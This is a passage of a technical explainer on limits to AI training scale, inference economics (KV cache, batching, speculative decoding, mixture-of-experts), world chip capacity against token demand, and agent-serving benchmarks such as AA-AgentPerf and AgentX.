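Several omissions make the limits too high. The simulated chips never fail, but a run at the utilization limit would need more than 20 times as many chips as the cluster for which Meta estimated its losses to failures. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider failures at that scale difficult but probably manageable. They also assume that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model always receive equal numbers of tokens and that each token goes to only one expert, whereas *Nemotron 3 Ultra* sends each token to more than one.

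A more direct problem is that the 2024 model leaves out attention. Attention accounts for a small share of the operations at ordinary text lengths, but even a step with few operations can add a delay. If attention doubles the number of multiplications that must run in sequence, the latency limit falls to a quarter of its previous value, about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Some models calculate attention in parallel with the rest of the layer, which avoids most of the added delay. Long texts also increase the data that chips have to move.

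The model covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, updates have to wait for attempts to finish, which can limit a three-month run to thousands of updates instead of billions. A developer who spends half of the compute budget on reinforcement learning would reach a limit on sequential work much earlier, although each update could use far more compute.

Other assumptions make the limits too low. A very valuable run might last longer than three months. With the fixed ratio, a nine-month run would raise both limits ninefold, though competitors might have better chips and methods by then. New optimizers could allow larger batches. Epoch AI also states the latency limit only for training that keeps the usual sequence of updates, and DiLoCo changes that sequence.

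Later work has tended to cite the limits without recalculating them. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) lists data movement among several hardware barriers and cites 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP from the earlier research. It describes the latency limit as the point where an update would have to take less time than a message between two servers. In the 2024 model, the limit comes much earlier, when an update would have to take less time than 400 sequential multiplications, each with its own delay. Citing the two figures again adds no evidence for them, and they change by factors of 100 or more with the batch size.

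### Distance from the largest known run

When Epoch AI published its companion article in 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected training to reach the utilization limit in around three years. In 2025, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as the largest run known in 2024. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027, in line with Epoch AI's forecast.

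On newer hardware they would probably not lose much efficiency at that point. The more cautious estimate for 2026 racks, about 10²⁹ FLOP, is 200 times Grok 4's compute, and the trend would reach it in late 2028. With growing batches, the limit is 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 80,000 times Grok 4's compute, and the trend would reach it about seven years after Grok 4. It would reach the original latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at around the same time, in early 2032.

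Money may well limit training runs before communication delays do. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰-FLOP run would cost more than a trillion dollars. Cheaper computation would lower that cost, but if it comes from faster arithmetic without faster networks, it would also lower the run size at which communication delays start to leave chips idle.

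## What limits a model's speed when it is used

A deployed model first processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Both phases take about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, but arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decoding.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Suppose one H100 runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process its tokens together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for all of them. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 0.7 seconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expects this phase to reach at least half the peak in practice. At half the peak, the chip takes 1.4 seconds, processing about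 7,000 tokens per second.

Writing is much slower because each new token depends on the one before it. The chip runs the whole model to choose one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole model again. Its fast internal memory is far too small for the weights, so it has to read all 70 gigabytes from main memory every time:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds per token.

A single user gets about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so that user occupies the whole chip while using 0.3% of its peak arithmetic rate.

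### Sharing the weights among users

A provider can avoid most of this waste by writing answers for many users at once. Each time a weight arrives from memory, the chip uses it for every user's next token. Erdil gives the time per token as

the larger of (weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2N × users ÷ peak rate).

The first term doesn't depend on the number of users, so as long as it is the larger one, adding a user slows nobody down. The two terms are equal at 21 ÷ 0.07, or about 300 users, which matches the balance point in the roofline model. At that point the chip generates about 14,000 tokens per second in total, or 48 for each user. With 600 users the total stays the same, and each user gets half as many tokens per second.

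At a rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $11.60 with one user and 4 cents with 300. Real savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia A800s in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token 2.6-fold. The cost would have fallen sixfold if the extra requests had not slowed the others.

### The KV cache

The main obstacle to large batches is the record the chip keeps of each conversation. To write a token, the model's attention step looks back at all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, every layer needs a key, a list of numbers that determines how relevant the token is, and a value, a list that carries its content. Recalculating these lists would mean reading the whole text again for each new token, so the chip stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is

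cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number.

Llama 3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. The keys and values for each token take up 163,840 numbers, or 164 kilobytes in 8-bit form. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights leave 10 gigabytes free, enough for about 61,000 tokens of conversation across all users. Split among 300 users, that is about 200 tokens each. If each user needs 2,000 tokens, only 30 users fit.

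Adding chips makes room for more users' caches, but the chips still need time to read them. Eight H100s have 570 gigabytes left after storing the model's weights, enough for 300 users with 10,000 tokens each. For every token, the chips have to read every user's cache, and users can't share caches. Even at peak memory speed and with no network delays, this reading takes so long that the chips calculate only about 43% of the time with 2,000 tokens per user, and 15% with 10,000.

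For very long texts, reading the cache takes nearly all the time, and adding users no longer helps. Erdil calculates that the chip then performs at most 2g operations per byte read with an 8-bit cache, where g is the number of attention heads that share each key and value. For Llama 3-70B, g is 8, which gives 16 operations per byte. An H100 needs about 590 to reach its peak speed, so it cannot exceed 2.7% of that peak. Older models that gave every head its own keys and values stay below 1%.

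Long conversations are expensive because the chips have to read the conversation's whole cache for each token they write. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token, so at 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. When they serve more than seven conversations of this length at once, they spend longer reading caches than reading the weights. At $2 an hour per H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written.

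### Smaller caches and cheaper storage

Model designers can shrink the cache by changing the attention step. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and uses it directly when generating text. This reduces the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's, and Erdil's model predicts that slow generation at long context becomes about six times cheaper. But attention takes about four times as much arithmetic, and from about 10,000 tokens of context, arithmetic can replace memory as the limit for such models.

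Another approach is to look back at less of the text. In sliding-window attention, a layer sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, so its cache stops growing. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two Chinese models, use three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention, which cuts the part of the cache that grows with the text to a quarter. Sparse attention can still reach the whole text but uses only a few selected tokens. All three methods risk missing information the model needs, and speed measurements don't show how often that happens.

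Providers can also move part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but larger. This helps when users return to the same text, as coding agents do when they resend their whole history with each request. In one case reported in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recalculating it took 2.5 seconds. In another, on a DeepSeek V4 model, storing caches this way raised output by 82% compared with recalculating whatever no longer fitted on the chips. Prices reflect this saving. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens for text that Claude Opus 5 already has in its cache and $25 per million for text that it writes.

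Extra memory on a chip increases the space for cache by a larger percentage than it increases total memory. Quilici and colleagues found room for about 22 million tokens of cache on a server of B200s and 43 million on one of B300s, although the B300 has only 50% more memory. This is probably because the weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the added memory goes to the cache.

### Mixture-of-experts models

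A mixture-of-experts model needs to read only the experts that its current tokens use. A single user of DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits therefore requires 37 gigabytes of reading per token instead of 671. Different users need different experts, however. If the model uses one expert in s and the choices are random, the share of experts that b users need between them is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so s is 32. Ten users need 27% of those experts, and a hundred need 96%. With a hundred users, the chips read almost the whole model, but each expert processes only a few tokens. By the same calculation as for the dense model, it takes about 5,400 users instead of 300 to fill the arithmetic units.

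Expert parallelism across a large group of closely linked chips makes large batches possible, because each chip reads fewer weights and uses them for more users. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the output per chip of a DeepSeek model on racks of 72 GB200s and on servers with eight B200s. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost vanished, because batches at that speed are small enough for eight chips.

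### Drafting several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chip has to read the large model. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks all of them in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. For each drafted token, the program compares the large model's probability, p, with the small model's, q. It accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token using a rule that corrects for the small model's bias. The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

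If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, a round produces on average

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens.

With an acceptance rate α of 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, each check yields an average of 3.4 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth as long to read from memory as a 70-billion-parameter one, so drafting five tokens and checking them once takes as long as generating 1.6 tokens the ordinary way. The larger model therefore generates text about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. Using his full model, which also includes network delays, he calculated rather than measured speed gains of 66% for Llama 3-70B and 100% for Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

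The method uses idle arithmetic units, so it helps less when a provider already keeps them busy. Checking five tokens for each user takes five times the arithmetic, so a chip that could otherwise serve 300 users reaches its arithmetic limit at about 60.

### Separate machines for the two phases

When the same chips read prompts and write answers, each job delays the other. In the H100 example, reading a 10,000-token prompt in one piece takes 1.4 seconds, during which every other user waits instead of receiving 67 tokens. Software can split the prompt into pieces and write other users' answers between them, but then the new user waits longer. Quilici and colleagues describe a change of this kind that raised output by 141% and nearly eliminated long pauses between tokens, but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

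A provider can avoid the conflict by reading prompts on one group of machines and writing answers on another. Patel and colleagues found that this produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed on Nvidia hardware. On AMD's MI355X it helped only at low speeds, which they attribute to immature software.

The prompt machine must send the finished cache to the writing machine. For 10,000 tokens on Llama 3-70B, the cache is 1.6 gigabytes, which takes 33 milliseconds to send over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. Poor software can make the transfer far slower. With another model, MiniMax M3, the software split the cache into thousands of small pieces, and one transfer in a hundred took more than 26 seconds. Combining the pieces reduced that to an eighth of a second.

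### Speed per user against total output

Users who want faster answers need more chips per copy of the model. Splitting the weights among n chips divides the reading time by n, but the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer. In Erdil's simplest model each combination takes longer as the group grows:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (n × bandwidth).

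For the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, one H100 takes 21 milliseconds, four take 5.9 and sixteen take 3.2. Using 64 chips is more expensive and also slower than using sixteen, at 4.8 milliseconds, because the extra communication takes more time than the faster reading saves.

At the best group size, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes writing about 26% faster. The square-root rule fits some older measurements well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

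The simple model also implies that the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it assumes unlimited bandwidth between chips. Real links have limited bandwidth, and the data that chips exchange grows with the number of users, so a provider that wants more speed has to serve fewer people at once. The measured penalty was much larger in one test described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time.

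A figure for a chip's output is therefore of little use without a speed per user. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, compared racks of Vera Rubin and GB300 chips on DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Rubin produced about twice as much output per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, four times as much at 200 and 5.4 times as much at 300. The GB300 could not run the test at 350. The jump at 300 occurred mainly because the GB300 was at the end of its range. The Rubin results came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which used a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second on coding-agent traffic, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

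### The shortest time per token

With enough chips, reading the weights stops being the main cost. The remaining time consists of small delays that occur one after another. Erdil allows about 4 microseconds to start each multiplication on an H100 and at least 6.8 to combine the results. With four multiplications in each of 80 layers, the delays add up to

80 × 4 × 10.8 microseconds ≈ 3.5 milliseconds per token.

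Even with infinitely fast memory and arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model could not write more than about 290 tokens per second this way. When Erdil also accounts for memory and network traffic, the maximum is 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s. These are the same kind of delays that set the latency limit in training, but they affect inference today because writing a token takes milliseconds, while a training update takes seconds.

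Tests on newer chips support this explanation. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from memory. GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, needs about 42 gigabytes of weights per token in 8 bits, so the server could generate at most about 1,500 tokens per second for one user. The best ordinary 8-bit result that SemiAnalysis recorded was 136 tokens per second. In 4 bits, the limit is about 3,000 and the best result was 256.

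TileRT, a program for Nvidia GPUs, removes many of the delays. Ordinary software starts thousands of small programs on the chip, one after another, while TileRT combines the whole model into one program that keeps running. It reached 494 tokens per second for GLM-5 in 8 bits, which is 3.6 times the 8-bit record with ordinary software but only a third of what the memory would allow. Its speed drops to 340 tokens per second when prompts are 8,000 tokens long instead of 1,000. It serves one user at a time on eight GPUs, and engineers must prepare it separately for each model design.

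Chips made for fast inference gain more speed by keeping the weights in memory on the processor itself and planning every data movement in advance. According to NVIDIA, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX at 100,000 tokens of context. Higher memory bandwidth alone does not explain such speeds. Erdil noted that earlier Groq chips each had up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but in 2024 they served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs.

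### How long a chain of reasoning takes

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A provider can run many chains at once, but the model has to generate each chain one token at a time. The table shows how long it would take to generate 100,000 tokens if each speed stayed constant.

| Setup | Tokens per second for one user | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs with large batches (SemiAnalysis) | 25 | 67 minutes |
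| 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, bandwidth limit | 48 | 35 minutes |
| The same model on 24 H100s (Erdil's model) | 152 | 11 minutes |
| GLM-5, fastest ordinary software | 256 | 6.5 minutes |
| GLM-5 with TileRT on eight B200s | 494 | 3.4 minutes |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 29 seconds |

Most of these times are underestimates, because the cache grows as the model writes. By the end of the chain, Llama 3-70B must read 16 gigabytes of cache for each token, on top of 70 gigabytes of weights. One H100 doesn't have room for that, but if it did, the chain would take 39 minutes instead of 35. The GLM-5 speeds come from answers of about 1,000 tokens and would probably fall further over a long chain. The Groq speed is the exception because it was reached with a long context, but the model was much smaller.

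At 25 tokens per second, a reinforcement-learning run that waits for attempts of this length can make at most about 21 updates a day.

### Delay before the first token

The time to process a prompt also grows with its length, at a rate that depends on the attention step. With full attention, doubling the prompt's length quadruples the work of relating tokens to one another and doubles the rest of the work.

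In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four commercial models took to produce their first token. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made mostly of text from old books, and asked for a one-word reply with reasoning switched off. A number that changed with every request kept the providers from reusing a cache for the long text. Epoch AI then fitted the delay with the formula

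delay = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, γ was clearly above zero, at 8.0 and 10.4. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 it was close to zero. Claude Opus 5 gave noisier results, which fit a straight line but don't rule out a fairly large γ. The table shows delays calculated from the fitted curves, with straight lines for the two Claude models.

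| Model | Delay at 100,000 tokens | Delay at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Despite quadratic growth, the GPT models are faster at most of the lengths they accept. On these curves, Terra is faster than Sonnet up to about 900,000 tokens, and Sol is faster than Opus throughout. But at 10 million tokens, which none of the four models accepts, the same curves give about 19 minutes for Sol and just over two minutes for Sonnet. Epoch AI presents extrapolations to that length as a stress test, not a forecast.

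Epoch AI concludes that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models than in OpenAI's. This is an inference, because neither company has published its designs and the measured delays also include network time and queueing. OpenAI's prices are consistent with the conclusion. It doubles the input price for GPT-5.6 requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. OpenAI may since have changed its approach. GPT-6 Sol has a γ of 11.7, much like its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Sol has a γ of 4.8. The newer model is a second slower at 50,000 tokens and more than two seconds faster at 850,000.

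## How much AI work the world's chips can serve

The tests in the previous section measured single systems. To estimate what all the world's chips could produce, analysts multiply four quantities:

output = chips in operation × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip × fraction of the time in use.

Sales figures give a fair idea of how many chips there are. How much work each chip can do depends on the model, the length of the text and the speed each user expects, so an estimate of world capacity holds only for one specified kind of work.

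### Epoch AI's estimate of supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce if every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 ran one model, Kimi K2.6. This Chinese mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI compute in FLOP/s. Epoch AI treats them as 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, with 72 chips in each, and requires that each user get at least 35 tokens per second.

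The calculation starts with one GB200 rack that serves B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 tokens of answer. For the whole group of requests,

arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds, and
memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The 869 milliseconds are the time to read 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answers. The term 0.5 × B is mostly the time to read each request's KV cache. Software can process new prompts while the chips write earlier answers, so arithmetic and memory traffic overlap, and the longer of the two sets the total time. The two take equally long at 869 requests. Beyond that, more requests don't increase total throughput, which levels off at about 670,000 tokens per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the two times are equal at 130 requests.

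A more detailed version, which includes speculative decoding, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model of the same design. The theory overestimated the measured output fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. It fit the measurements best with 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the theory gives 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack, or about 5,600 per chip.

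| Prompt and answer (tokens) | World output (tokens written per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts the output 40-fold, because the work of attention grows faster than the prompt.

These figures are high in one respect, because they assume that all the chips serve users all the time. If half the chips served users and were busy 60% of the time (the 60% is a guess), the range would fall to between 150 million and 6 billion. The choice of model matters as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's price is close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. The figure for a full 72-chip rack is an extrapolation, because the largest measured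 runs used far fewer chips.

The long-prompt figure is probably too low for coding agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. Epoch AI assumed that each request is a single exchange and that the chips process its whole prompt, but agents mostly resend text that is already in the cache. In an example session from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, 92.6% of the input came from the cache. At that rate, a 128,000-token prompt contains about 9,500 new tokens, and processing it takes roughly 7 to 13 times less arithmetic. Reading the caches would then become the limit, but the racks could still write several times as many tokens.

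### Demand

Google said that it processed 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. At eight input tokens per output token, about 130 million of those were output. The research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second. At the same ratio, about 570 million of those were output. Even the reduced supply figure for short prompts, 6 billion output tokens per second, is about ten times that.

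Epoch AI also estimated what software engineers alone might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of the developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers used AI daily, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion at the Apple engineers' rate. With the longest prompts, the chips in the estimate could not supply 4 billion.

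Epoch AI expects supply for a fixed model and prompt length to grow 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but arithmetic throughput would eventually become the limit. Google's and Exponential View's token counts both grew about tenfold in a year. If those rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9-fold each year, and a tenfold surplus would last just over two years.

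The tenfold growth is the weakest part of this comparison. Much of it may come from small, cheap models, which use far less compute per token than Kimi K2.6, and price changes also affected it. GPU prices and usage limits give some independent evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Anthropic has cut usage quotas at busy hours. If a shortage develops, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to cost more and everyday users to move to smaller models that keep improving.

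### Why FLOP/s is a poor measure of capacity

GB200 and GB300 racks have the same 8-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but the GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, compared with 13.4 for the GB200. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so a 262,000-token conversation needs 9 gigabytes. After loading the weights, the GB300 rack has room for about 2,200 such conversations and the GB200 rack for 1,400. The extra memory matters for agents because an agent still needs its cache while it waits for a tool. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) therefore describes agent workloads by both the operations per byte moved and the memory required relative to the batch size.

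Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for such differences, bandwidth, and support for short number formats. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only about 2.5 times that of one H200.

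In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li applied the index to all AI chips sold and found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 supplied 73% of the agent capacity but 50% of the peak compute. Per unit of 8-bit compute, Blackwell chips therefore provide 2.7 times as much agent capacity as the rest. Their advantages over the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) are more memory and bandwidth, 4-bit arithmetic and, for many of them, 72-chip racks.

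The index covers only hardware, so the 4.6-fold growth excludes gains from better software. Real output may have grown faster or slower. When Epoch AI checked the index against measurements of Kimi K3, a larger model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predicted throughput, real growth was less than 4.6-fold.

Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. Each GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but Epoch AI expects Vera Rubin to have only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

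### Replaying recorded agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well systems serve agents. Both replay recorded coding sessions, so every system receives the same kind of traffic, and neither grades the agents' work.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf in June. The test replays sessions that the company recorded while three open models fixed problems in public software projects. Sessions have up to 200 steps, and requests average 27,000 input tokens. The replay pauses after each tool call, typically for about a second. In the first version, testers added agents until the system missed its speed targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the slowest of three service levels required 20 tokens per second in at least three quarters of requests and a first token within 10 seconds in 95% of them. The table gives results at that level from *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*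 (2026). The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026).

| System | Agents per megawatt | Who configured it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 61,354 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B300 | 21,053 | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,594 | Artificial Analysis |

The B300 and GB300 are nearly the same chip, so the threefold gap between them is probably due mostly to the GB300's larger rack. The 24-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 is harder to interpret, because Nvidia tuned only the newer system, and Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 and MI355X may have more room to improve. The power figure covers only the accelerators and their memory. A data centre also powers other processors, networks and cooling, so it supports fewer agents per megawatt than the table shows.

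Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test now runs each system at fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against the speed each request gets. Total throughput includes input tokens read from the cache, so it can't be compared directly with counts of output tokens.

SemiAnalysis released the other benchmark, AgentX, in August. It uses 393 sessions SemiAnalysis recorded from its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives medians of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. In 44% of sessions the agent started subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel. SemiAnalysis replaced the text with artificial tokens but kept the lengths, repeated passages and pauses. Each simulated user sends a request only when the earlier requests it depends on have finished.

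AgentX also fixes the share of drafted tokens that speculative decoding accepts, because artificial text would distort that share. It limits how much ordinary server memory the caches can use. After a warm-up, testers spend an hour recording the tokens generated per chip, the speed each user gets, the wait for the first token, the source of each cached passage and the cost.

The results vary greatly by model. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's racks were its most competitive systems on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the smaller MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-chip servers produced more per dollar than the racks, partly because the software that directs requests to chips became a bottleneck. AMD's MI355X gave more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack on Kimi K3 for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds, but on Qwen3.5 it was more than 20 times slower than Nvidia's chips at 90 tokens per second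 per user. Such large differences between models on the same chip come mainly from software.

This makes the largest published ratios unreliable as measures of hardware. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200 servers on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues note that developers have hardly adapted the Kimi K3 software to Hopper chips such as the H200, which probably explains much of the difference between the two ratios.

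Chip makers and AI companies helped develop both benchmarks. Artificial Analysis designed AA-AgentPerf over a year with chip companies, inference providers and buyers. SemiAnalysis says it spent more than $3 million on the AgentX dataset. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD and the storage company Weka contributed to AgentX, and Anthropic staff changed Claude Code to make the recordings possible. SemiAnalysis also thanks Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, among others, for support. Vendors therefore know both tests well and can tune their systems for them. Artificial Analysis keeps its full set of sessions private to make such tuning harder, while SemiAnalysis publishes its data and code so that others can check the results.

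### Training, experiments and users

A developer has to divide its chips among training new models, running experiments and serving users. The line between training and inference is less clear than it used to be, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts, and that work counts as research compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

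The table shows how much compute the five best-supplied developers used in December 2025, including research, training and inference. The last column assumes that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
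| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 38% of the total. The 16 million figure is uncertain because it depends on how long sold chips take to install. Companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of three months. If the delay were six months, only 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had about half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems (such as those that choose posts and advertisements), models from smaller developers, and systems for images or biology.

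The leading developers can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking over chips from other uses. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, plus part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two companies together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow only as fast as chip production.

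### Copies of one model

After training a model, a cluster can run many copies of it. Each copy is one conversation or agent at work, and copies on the same rack share one set of weights. For example, Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300s, or about 146 racks. At 8 bits per weight, Beam's weights take up about 0.5 terabytes.

Suppose that Beam needs 35 kilobytes of cache per token, like Kimi K2.6, and that Epoch AI's corrections apply. Each rack then reads 173 terabytes per second, and each token has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. At 20 tokens per second, a rack has 50 milliseconds per token. After the delay, it can read 7.8 terabytes, of which 0.5 are weights. With 100,000 tokens of context, each copy has a cache of 3.5 gigabytes, so the rack can run

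7.3 TB ÷ 3.5 GB ≈ 2,080 copies,

and the whole cluster about 300,000. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. It ignores the time to read prompts, which would lower the numbers, and speculative decoding, which would raise them.

| Tokens per second for each copy | Copies with 10,000 tokens of context | Copies with 100,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 million | 300,000 |
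| 50 | 870,000 | 87,000 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 15,000 |

Ten times as much context means a tenth as many copies, because each cache is ten times as large. Making each copy five times as fast leaves a twentieth as many. This is because at 100 tokens per second the rack has 10 milliseconds per token, and the fixed delay and reading the weights take up nearly 8 of them. An estimate from peak 8-bit arithmetic alone would give 56 million copies at 20 tokens per second, regardless of context length.

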